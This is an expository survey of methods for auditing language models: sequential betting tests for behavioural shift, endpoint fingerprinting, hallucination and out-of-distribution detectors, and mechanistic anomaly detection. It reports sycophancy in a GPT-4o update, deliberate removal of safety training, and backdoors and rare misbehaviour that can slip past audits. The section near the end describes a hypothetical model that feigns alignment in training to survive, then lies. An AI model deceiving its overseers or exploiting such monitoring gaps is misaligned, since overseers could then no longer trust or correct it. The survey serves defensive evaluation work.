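Fine-tuning a language model for one task can change how it behaves on others. A company may keep training a model after it has passed a safety evaluation, and a regulator may have only API access to later versions of a certified model. Repeating the full evaluation after every update would be slow and expensive. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cheaper check of whether the updated model still behaves like the original in one chosen respect.

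The auditor first picks a behaviour function, which scores each output from 0 to 1. It could be a toxicity classifier, a measure of translation quality or another language model acting as a grader. The original model and the updated model answer the same prompts, which gives two distributions of scores, $P$ and $P'$. The null hypothesis is that they differ by at most a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{D}(P,P')\le\epsilon,\qquad \mathcal{D}(P,P')=\sup_{\phi}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{b\sim P}[\phi(b)]-\mathbb{E}_{b'\sim P'}[\phi(b')]\Big)$$

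Here $b$ and $b'$ are scores drawn from $P$ and $P'$, and $\phi$ ranges over the functions that a small neural network can represent, with values between −½ and ½. The distance is the largest average gap between $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ over all such functions.

Even with a tolerance of zero, the test detects only changes in the distribution of scores, so a model that rewords all its answers will pass if that distribution stays the same. The test is still stricter than a comparison of averages. If one model always scores 0.1 for toxicity, and another scores 1 on a tenth of prompts and 0 on the rest, their averages are equal but the test can tell them apart.

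### Testing by betting

Most of the tests described so far require the auditor to choose a sample size in advance. An auditor who instead checks the p-value after every batch, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, will raise too many false alarms. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that with unlimited checking, a false alarm is eventually certain.

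Testing by betting removes this problem. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, one prompt at a time:

1. Both models answer a new prompt, and the behaviour function gives the original's answer a score of $b$ and the updated model's answer a score of $b'$.
2. The auditor multiplies the bettor's wealth by the betting score

$$S=\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

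3. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.
4. Otherwise, the auditor retrains $\phi$ on all the scores so far, to make it better at telling the two models apart, and moves on to the next prompt.

The bettor must fix $\phi$ before seeing the new scores. If the null hypothesis is true, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$, which is never more than $e^{\epsilon}$, so no strategy makes money on average. Statisticians call a quantity with this property an e-value, and the running wealth an e-process.

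For an error rate of 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis only if the wealth reaches 20. Let $p$ be the probability that this happens when the null hypothesis is true. A bettor who stopped at that point would have an expected wealth of at least $20p$, but the expected wealth can't exceed 1, so $p$ is at most 5%. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds over the whole run of prompts, so the auditor may stop at any time or continue until the budget runs out.

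If the bettor's wealth grows by 5% per prompt, it passes 20 after 62 prompts. A tolerance of 0.02 divides the growth factor for each prompt by $e^{0.02}$, which cuts the gain to about 2.9% and raises the number of prompts to 105. With a tolerance of 0.05, the wealth would shrink and the auditor would never reject.

In practice, gains vary from prompt to prompt, which slows the test down. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.25 for a harmless answer and −0.25 for a toxic one. The wealth grows by half when only the updated model's answer is toxic, halves when only the original's is, and otherwise stays the same. If the wealth grows on 15% of prompts and halves on 5%, the average gain is again 5%. But a win followed by a loss leaves the bettor with 75% of the starting amount, so over many prompts the wealth grows by only about 2.7% per prompt. The wealth now takes about 115 prompts to reach 20, or nearly 490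 with a tolerance of 0.02.

If $\phi$ is limited to values between −0.25 and 0.25, the distance in this example is 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.03, the wealth would tend to shrink even though the distance is larger than the tolerance. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any change larger than the tolerance, but they assume that the bets keep increasing the wealth. That assumption may not hold for a change only slightly above the tolerance.

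### Removing the safety training from three models

To test the method with a tolerance of zero, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) on 50,000 instructions paired with unsafe responses. They saved ten checkpoints of each model. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Perspective API, a classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored the continuations for toxicity.

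Each checkpoint was tested 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts per run. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for those further away. Results for the other two models were similar.

To measure false positives, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false positive rate stayed below 5% for all three models with up to 4,000 prompts. However, they did only 24 runs per model. Even no false alarms in 24 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 10%, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence here than the experiment.

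The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a classical two-sample test, gave a false alarm in 4 of 72 runs when repeated after every 25 prompts, compared with 1 of 72 for the betting test. That difference could easily be chance, but there is little theoretical doubt that repeating an ordinary test inflates its error rate.

### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance of zero is too strict for a developer who expects an update to change the scores a little. Richter and colleagues tried setting the tolerance by measuring a change that people already accept. When they changed Llama 3's sampling settings, including raising the temperature, its toxicity scores moved by a distance of 0.0038. They then fine-tuned the model on five groups of tasks unrelated to safety, such as translation and turning code into text. All five versions became more toxic, and the test detected every one in all 24 runs with a tolerance of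 0.0038. One version was further from the original than a model deliberately trained to refuse less (at 0.076).

Detection fell, as it should, as the tolerance rose towards a version's estimated distance from the original. For one version, the test still rejected the null hypothesis in 3 of 24 runs at tolerances above the estimated distance. If the true error rate were 5%, three or more rejections would happen about 12% of the time, so this may be chance, or the estimate may have been too low.

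A translation experiment shows how much an audit's result depends on the tolerance. The behaviour function was BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation. The researchers set the tolerance to the change caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. They then compared Llama 3 without examples to Aya-23, a multilingual model.

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
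| Llama 3, plain prompt | 0.168 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3, with examples | 0.177 | 0.121 |
| Aya-23, plain prompt | 0.297 | 0.123 |
| Tolerance | 0.0072 | 0.0604 |
| Result | Difference detected in nearly all runs after 100 prompts | No difference detected in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts |

Among the larger models, Aya-23's average BLEU score was 55% higher than Llama 3's, but the test did not detect a change, because adding examples had moved Llama 3's scores by nearly as much. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also scored less than half as high as the 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers had noticed the smaller model adding unnecessary English text to its translations, so the scores may partly reflect formatting. For the smaller models, the test detected a change, which was an improvement.

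The tolerance is also hard to interpret. If a scorer returned only 0 or 1, a distance of 0.02 would mean a difference of at least two percentage points in how often the models produce toxic output. On a million outputs, that is 20,000 additional toxic ones, which a regulator might not accept. Continuous scores can't be translated so simply. The estimated distance also depends on how much data the network has learned from. For two of the altered checkpoints, it kept rising until the researchers had used all of RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 prompts. Someone therefore has to justify the tolerance for each use, and a regulator and a developer could reasonably disagree about it.

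### What the behaviour function doesn't measure

The test can detect only changes that affect the score on the chosen prompts. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and then withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI, its pre-launch evaluations had generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off". A toxicity audit would probably have missed the problem too, because flattery is rarely toxic.

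Rare behaviour is difficult to detect even with the right behaviour function. A single prompt can at most double the bettor's wealth, so reaching 20 takes at least five prompts on which the models differ. If the updated model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, encountering five of them takes about 5,000 prompts on average. A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase may never appear, and Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find one.

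Errors in the scorer also matter. Random errors mostly slow the test down. When the researchers added noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates. Systematic errors are worse. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the classifier. Early versions rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later research found that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. The test could therefore flag an update that led a model to discuss gay people more often, and might miss one that made it abusive in Hindi.

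The scorer can also change while the model stays the same. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used Perspective to rescore the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts about two and a half years after the original scoring. The number rated as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Richter and colleagues' test largely avoids this problem if the auditor scores both models' answers at the same time, but not if the auditor uses scores saved from the original evaluation. Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the toxicity audit with the same scorer.

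The baseline can also be flawed. If the original model deceived its users and the safety evaluation missed it, an update that deceives them equally often will pass. Small changes can also accumulate. Ten updates that each move the scores by 0.02 could move them by 0.2 in total, and each would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.02 if the auditor compared it only with the previous version. Comparing every update with the certified version prevents this, but that version has to remain available to run.

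### Searching for changes nobody specified

Some newer methods look for differences without a preset behaviour function. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the original and altered models and have it describe a difference. A second language model then uses this description to judge whether the original or altered model wrote each new answer. The researchers keep the description only if these judgements pass a statistical test, corrected for the number of descriptions tried.

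In a trial where the correct answer was known, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one description matched the persona, even though they counted only descriptions based on prompts about other personas. They also examined a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on another model's reasoning. With one set of prompts, an average of 108 of 135 descriptions passed the test, with an average AUROC of 0.74, so most of these differences were real but far from obvious in a single answer.

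The prompts still limit what this method can find. Google DeepMind instead built agents that write their own prompts while they look for differences between two models. One agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. In a test on a model trained to assume that its user is female, the agents missed that change but reported several other differences, which seemed to be real.

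Zhou, Vossler and colleagues apply betting to audits in which the auditor chooses each prompt based on earlier results. The null hypothesis is that the model meets a minimum standard on every sufficiently large group of inputs. Suppose the standard is 90% correct answers, and the auditor bets that accuracy on some group is only 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each right answer by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78, so three wrong answers in a row are enough to reject the null hypothesis at a 5% error rate. Concluding that the model meets the standard is much harder to justify, because passing the audit shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find a failure, unless the strategy is good enough to find any failure that exists.

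### Behavioural fingerprints and continuous monitoring

Betting can also combine evidence from repeated checks of a live service. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, which sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts every few hours. The embeddings of the replies form a behavioural fingerprint. For each prompt, the monitor compares the new embeddings $Y$ with the baseline embeddings $X$ by their energy distance:

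$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

Here $X'$ and $Y'$ are further independent replies from the same two sources. The distance is zero if the distributions match. The monitor sums the distances over all prompts, and a permutation test gives a p-value.

It then uses e-values to combine the p-values from successive fingerprints. One standard conversion turns a p-value $p$ into the e-value $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A single p-value of 0.1 is unremarkable, but multiplying the e-values from seven in a row gives a wealth of about 25. This multiplication assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they all use the same baseline fingerprint. An unusual baseline could therefore lower every p-value at once and cause a false alarm.

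In controlled trials, the first fingerprint after a change was enough for the monitor to detect a new model family, a new version, different inference software or 8-bit compression. It needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, the monitor was run on commercial endpoints serving Kimi K2. Nearly every fingerprint from the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, but it detected no changes at the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer. Another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm in December coincided with a move to different hardware.

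These fingerprints have no tolerance for small changes and, like other tests for any change in output, don't show whether a model has become less safe. The monitor also resets its baseline to the latest fingerprint after each alarm. This is convenient for tracking stability, but in a safety audit it would make a harmful update the baseline for later checks.

Richter and colleagues' test has a different problem if an auditor leaves it running on a live service. With a tolerance of 0.02, the bettor's wealth falls to about two billionths after 1,000 prompts without a change, even if the bettor stakes nothing. If the model then changed, a bettor making a steady gain of 5% per prompt would need about 700 prompts just to bring the wealth back to 1.

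*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the bettor a new unit of wealth with every observation. It also replaces the second model with a stored sample of normal data, and as few as 30 items worked well in the experiments. However, the guarantee is weaker because it limits how often false alarms occur on average, not the chance of ever having one, and it is only approximate when the stored sample is small. With a threshold of 20, the average wait for a false alarm could be as short as 20 observations, so an auditor who wants an average wait of at least 10,000 has to set the threshold at 10,000.

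## Flagging a language model's wrong answers as out-of-distribution

An audit of thousands of a language model's answers doesn't show a user whether the one answer they received is right. A possible shortcut is to flag an answer if it, or the question, looks unlike the model's training data. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tried this with models that summarize or translate, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. Their summarization model was trained on BBC news articles, and one common failure was to summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

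Their remedy is selective generation, which scores every output and withholds those with the worst scores. Perplexity, the obvious score, did poorly at recognizing unfamiliar material. With BBC articles as the reference, it detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.42, so the model was usually more confident about those articles than about BBC ones. Perplexity did better on Reddit posts and dialogues (0.80 to 0.91). For the translation model, its AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.66 across nine unfamiliar datasets.

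### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues turned to the model's activations instead. They averaged the final-layer activations over all the tokens of a text, which gave one vector $z$ for the input and another for the output. They then measured the squared Mahalanobis distance of each vector from the training examples. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance from a second, broader cloud of background text:

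$$\text{RMD}(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)-(z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training examples, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are those of the background data, which for summaries came from a large collection of web pages. Apart from a constant, this score is twice the log-likelihood ratio of two Gaussians, similar to the likelihood ratios that researchers tried on images of house numbers.

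The subtraction can help with the problem of the unknown direction. In the earlier example, where anomalies shifted the mean of only one of 1,000 features (from 0 to 3), Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.56. Suppose the background has the same shift in that feature and otherwise matches the reference. The terms for the other features cancel, leaving $x_1^2-(x_1-3)^2=6x_1-9$, and the AUROC returns to 0.98. But if the anomalies differed only in some other feature, the terms for that feature would cancel too, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

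The subtraction raised the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.65 to 0.83 when the detector used the inputs, and from 0.94 to 0.96 when it used the generated summaries. It lowered the AUROC for legal texts given to the translation model from 0.51 to 0.39, perhaps because their vocabulary overlapped heavily with the training data.

Recognizing an article's source is different from recognizing a bad summary. To test whether out-of-distribution scores track summary quality, Ren and colleagues paid people to rate summaries of BBC articles, CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit posts and chat dialogues from 1 to 5. They compared the scores with the ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

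| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among BBC articles, the distance was almost useless for telling good summaries from bad ones. It predicted quality across all four sources because it identified the kinds of text that the model summarized badly. Perplexity, by contrast, did poorly on the chat dialogues, where its correlation with quality fell to 0.068. Combining the two worked best overall. With the combined score, the system withheld summaries of Reddit posts and chats first, and withheld almost no news summaries until it had withheld 30% of all outputs.

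### What averaging discards

The 2026 method *AP-OOD* addresses a weakness of representing a text by the average of its token vectors, as Ren and colleagues do. Suppose a text has two tokens, each with two coordinates. In normal texts, the tokens are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In anomalous texts, they are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't tell them apart.

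AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a query vector $w$ from normal texts and gives each token $z_s$ a weight proportional to $e^{\beta w\cdot z_s}$, where $\beta$ controls how unequal the weights are. For example, suppose $w=(1,1)$, $\beta=1$, and the products $w\cdot z_s$ in a normal text are 2 and −2. The weights are then 0.982 and 0.018, and the weighted average of the products is 1.93. In an anomalous text where both products are 0, the average is 0, so the weighted average distinguishes the two texts. When $\beta=0$, all tokens have equal weight, and the full method, which sums squared differences over many queries, reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

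On the summarization task, with a threshold that flags 5% of BBC articles, AP-OOD missed 4.7% of out-of-distribution articles on average, compared with 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the figures were 12.9% and 92.2%. Results were much weaker for translation, where AP-OOD missed about 70% of out-of-distribution sentences when it used the model's outputs, compared with 77% for perplexity and 84% for Mahalanobis distance. The researchers suggest that perplexity is more competitive in translation because a source sentence can be translated in only a few ways, so high perplexity is more likely to indicate unfamiliar material than it is in summarization, where many different summaries can be equally good.

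*AP-OOD* distinguishes OOD detection from hallucination detection, which looks for questions that a model is unlikely to answer truthfully. The paper also notes that it is hard to say what is out-of-distribution for a large language model, because training has several stages and the data are often secret.

### The next token as a class

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) try to connect the two tasks. They count any incorrect answer as a hallucination, which is a broader use of the word than in research on diffusion models. They compare a language model that must choose a next token even when it hasn't learned the answer to an image classifier that must choose one of its known labels even for a kind of object that wasn't in its training data.

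The choice of a token is also a classification in a literal sense. At each step, the model computes a feature vector $z$, and its last layer gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a logit $\ell_v=w_v\cdot z+b_v$, where $w_v$ and $b_v$ are learned weights. The token $\hat c$ with the highest logit is the model's first choice. Liu and colleagues adapt two scores from image classifiers:

$$\text{NCI}=\frac{(z-\mu)\cdot w_{\hat c}}{\|z-\mu\|},\qquad \text{fDBD}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c}\frac{\ell_{\hat c}-\ell_c}{\|w_{\hat c}-w_c\|\,\|z-\mu\|}$$

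NCI measures how well the features line up with the weights of the chosen token. fDBD measures how far the features would have to move before another token scored higher than the chosen one, averaged over the $k$ most likely alternatives. The detector averages either score over all the tokens in an answer, and a low average suggests an error.

Suppose fDBD is applied to two tokens and two features, with weights of (2, 0) for token A and (0, 2) for token B, and with $b$ and $\mu$ equal to zero. Features of (3, 1) give logits of 6 and 2. The distance to the boundary between the tokens is 4/2.83 = 1.41, and dividing by the length of the feature vector gives a score of 0.45. Features of (2.2, 1.8) also make A the first choice, but the score is only 0.10 because a small change in the features would switch the choice to B.

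In an image classifier, $\mu$ is the average of the training features. Language models have far too much training data to compute this average, so Liu and colleagues use the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary, which is zero in the Llama model they study. This choice worked better than an average taken from the training questions of one of their benchmarks (AUROC of 0.66 versus 0.63).

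These detectors therefore have no nominal data to compare against. They measure how decisively the model chooses each token, which is a form of uncertainty. The ImageNet experiments showed that uncertainty is a poor guide to whether an item is out-of-distribution. That weakness matters less here because the aim is to find errors, whatever their cause.

The main experiments used two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, in versions trained to follow instructions. The models reasoned step by step through commonsense questions (CSQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and algebra problems (AQuA). Among the competing methods, P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between several answers to the same question, and semantic entropy measures how much those answers differ in meaning. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers:

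| Method | Llama: CSQA | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: AQuA | Qwen: CSQA | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| NCI | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
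| fDBD, with tuned $k$ | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

fDBD was as good as or better than the other methods throughout, and added only about 2% to the time per token. It also beat perplexity on a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, with AUROCs of 0.66, 0.81 and 0.65 on the three benchmarks. These are useful improvements, but they don't make a reliable detector. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.76 would mean catching about a quarter of the wrong answers at a 5% false positive rate. Liu and colleagues add that the advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where an answer is only a few tokens long.

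### Disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy compares an answer with other answers that the same model could have given. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed it to find confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). For example, when asked which mutation the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may answer correctly on one attempt and name a different mutation on the next.

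1. The model answers the same question ten times with random sampling.
2. A second language model checks whether each pair of answers entail each other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" do, so they go into the same cluster.
3. The detector computes the entropy of the clusters. In the simplest version, $p_i$ is the share of answers in cluster $i$:

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

If ten answers split into clusters of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats. It would be 2.30 nats if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they all had the same meaning, even if the model worded them differently.

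Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with one-sentence answers. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations and labelled answers.

These results are much better than those for semantic entropy in Liu and colleagues' table. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem can take different routes, which makes it hard to decide whether they mean the same thing. The comparison may also understate how well semantic entropy can perform, because Liu and colleagues drew only three samples per question, which limits the count-based version to values of 0, 0.64 and 1.10. More samples may not help much with reasoning, though. When they gave SelfCheckGPT ten samples instead of three on the algebra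 problems, its AUROC rose only from 0.660 to 0.665.

### From unusual to wrong

All these detectors depend on some link between an answer being unusual and its being wrong. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a framework for detecting hallucinations, relies on the explicit assumption that hallucinated content has "unusual distributional patterns" compared with typical responses to similar queries.

Flagging rare answers fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose the 7–2–1 split comes from a question about the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Canberra" seven times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. A detector that flags the rare answers is right every time. If the counts for "Canberra" and "Sydney" are swapped, the same detector flags the two correct answers and accepts seven false ones. The entropy is 0.80 in both cases because it depends only on the sizes of the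 clusters, so it can indicate that the question is risky but not which answer is right.

If the model answers "Sydney" all ten times, the entropy is 0, so the method gives no warning. Even a model that gives the same wrong answer only 90% of the time will give it ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such cases from their claims, noting that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

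Consistent errors are not rare. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, all ten answers were identical. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that larger models make fewer errors that vary between samples than smaller models do, but roughly as many consistent errors.

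Tan and colleagues then compared how well detectors find the two kinds of error. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and two question sets:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
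| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result in the first row is almost true by definition, because the researchers selected errors with no disagreement. The other rows are better evidence that the problem also affects methods other than semantic entropy. Token probability did little better than chance on self-consistent errors, and even a classifier with access to the activations and labelled examples performed worse on them.

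Training a model to follow instructions seems to make false answers look more normal. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave 22,267 factual questions to five models, before and after such training. They recorded the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities, which is the reciprocal of perplexity, and treated answers at 0.95 or above as confident. Their counts show how often a detector that flags everything below 0.95 would fail in each direction for the trained models:

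| Instruction-tuned model | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 51% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16% | 30% |

Before the training, the same detector would have missed at most 1% of wrong answers but flagged 75–89% of correct ones. The trained models are more confident in general, which accounts for part of the change. But the share of confident (unflagged) answers that are wrong also rose, from 3–4% to 11–26%.

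When Huang and colleagues sampled each of the trained models' confident errors ten more times, 68.4% of them stayed the same. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for the original models to 0.51 for the trained ones. The 0.51 is unusually low. Li, Dai and Li measured 0.66 to 0.78 on three other instruction-tuned models, and Farquhar and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models. Differences in sampling and question choice may explain some of the gap.

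Huang and colleagues also found that, in one model, the gap in logits between a confidently wrong token and competing tokens grows to more than 4 points in the last layers. fDBD is based on such gaps, so it would probably rate many of these answers as safe. Liu and colleagues don't report results for consistent errors separately, but they tested their scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On that set, NCI had an AUROC of 0.68 and perplexity had 0.64.

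Correct answers can look unusual for harmless reasons. Token probability falls when there are several good ways to word an answer, which may account for some of the correct answers flagged in the table above. Semantic entropy avoids most of this problem, but it can be too strict when grouping answers by meaning. In one example, a model correctly answered that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998. Some of the sampled answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the detector treated them as different meanings and flagged the correct answer as a confabulation.

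### Making consistent errors easier to find

Li, Dai and Li tried to make errors less repetitive by training models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer. A model trained this way should vary only the wording of answers it has learned, but also vary the content when it hasn't learned the answer. For a Qwen model on trivia questions, the best version of this training raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.732 to 0.839. Ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.803, so variety in the training answers explains only part of the improvement.

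Tan and colleagues instead used a second model, because different models seldom make the same consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The second model is given the question and the first model's answer, and a classifier trained on the second model's activations predicts whether the answer is correct. Combining this classifier with the one for the first model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. A larger second model from a different family tended to help most.

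Unlike semantic entropy, this approach needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers. It also worked less well when the researchers trained the classifiers on one question set and tested them on another, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.88 on self-consistent errors. It could still miss a misconception that both models learned from similar training data, because the answer would not be unusual for the second model.

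## Detecting unusual internal processing in models trained to make errors

A model can also produce an ordinary-looking output through unusual internal processing. In November 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output when the model's internal processing differs from its processing on trusted examples. The main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or extracting what a model knows.) Normally the cameras show the diamond because it is still there. If a thief swaps it for a good fake, the cameras show the same picture, so checking the picture reveals nothing wrong. But a model that correctly predicts this picture has to do so for a different reason.

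The same approach might expose a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Such a model could answer honestly during training because it expects this to help it survive, then give false answers when it can gain from them. ARC hopes that even plausible false answers would come from a different mechanism than the honest ones.

For this to work as an alignment check, several things have to be true:

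- The trusted examples are clean. Correct outputs aren't enough, because a model can give a correct answer for a bad reason.
- Good and bad behaviour use different mechanisms. This is debatable for a model that always does whatever serves its own goals, because it may follow the same strategy when it is honest and when it lies. Whether the lie counts as a new mechanism depends on how finely the detector divides them.
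- The detector can measure the difference.

ARC's proposal allows for a few of the trusted cases to be bad. Suppose reason A accounts for 60% of the trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe, reason B for 39.9% and reason C for 0.1%, and the evaluator thinks that at most 0.5% of the cases could be bad. A and B together explain 99.9%, so C could be a form of tampering, and the detector flags any new case that depends on it. It accepts cases that depend on B, because A and C together explain only 60.1%, less than the required 99.5%.

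The main objection is that reason C could also be harmless. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a clever defence against a thief is as new to the detector as tampering with the cameras. ARC accepts that the method could "work too well" in this way. One proposed remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence affects both sensors through a single cause, the diamond being safe, while a thief has to fool each one separately. False alarms may also be acceptable where people can review every flagged case.

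A larger obstacle was that nobody had a precise definition of a "reason" that could be computed for a large network. In *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, Carranza, Pai and colleagues (2023) described how to define useful probability distributions over activations for this purpose as an open question. Most experiments have used simple statistics of the activations as a substitute.

### Alice, Bob and the problem with names

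To test a detector, researchers need a model known to process some prompts differently. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", the model increases the first digit of the sum by one, so it treats 12 + 14 = 36 as correct. When asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, it checks whether the city is in the Eastern one, which gives the right answer for Tokyo and the wrong one for New York. It judges whether a review is positive by looking for words from a list of 2,000 positive ones.

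Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector only to Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, then tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. This setup imitates a situation in which people can check a model's simple answers but not its difficult ones. The best versions of the detector had an average AUROC of 0.95.

However, every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could get a perfect score by detecting only that the name was missing. Mahalanobis distance makes this especially easy because it magnifies differences in directions where the reference activations hardly vary. Suppose one coordinate of the activations depends on the name. For Alice it averages 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and for Bob it is 0.5. A Bob prompt is then 10 standard deviations from the mean, whatever rule Bob uses. If the trusted prompts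 contained various names, and the standard deviation were 0.5 around the same mean, the Bob prompt would be only one standard deviation away.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts contained 4 of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts contained the other 12 and 12 Bob-like names. All the names in the test were new to the detector, so it could no longer succeed by flagging any unfamiliar name.

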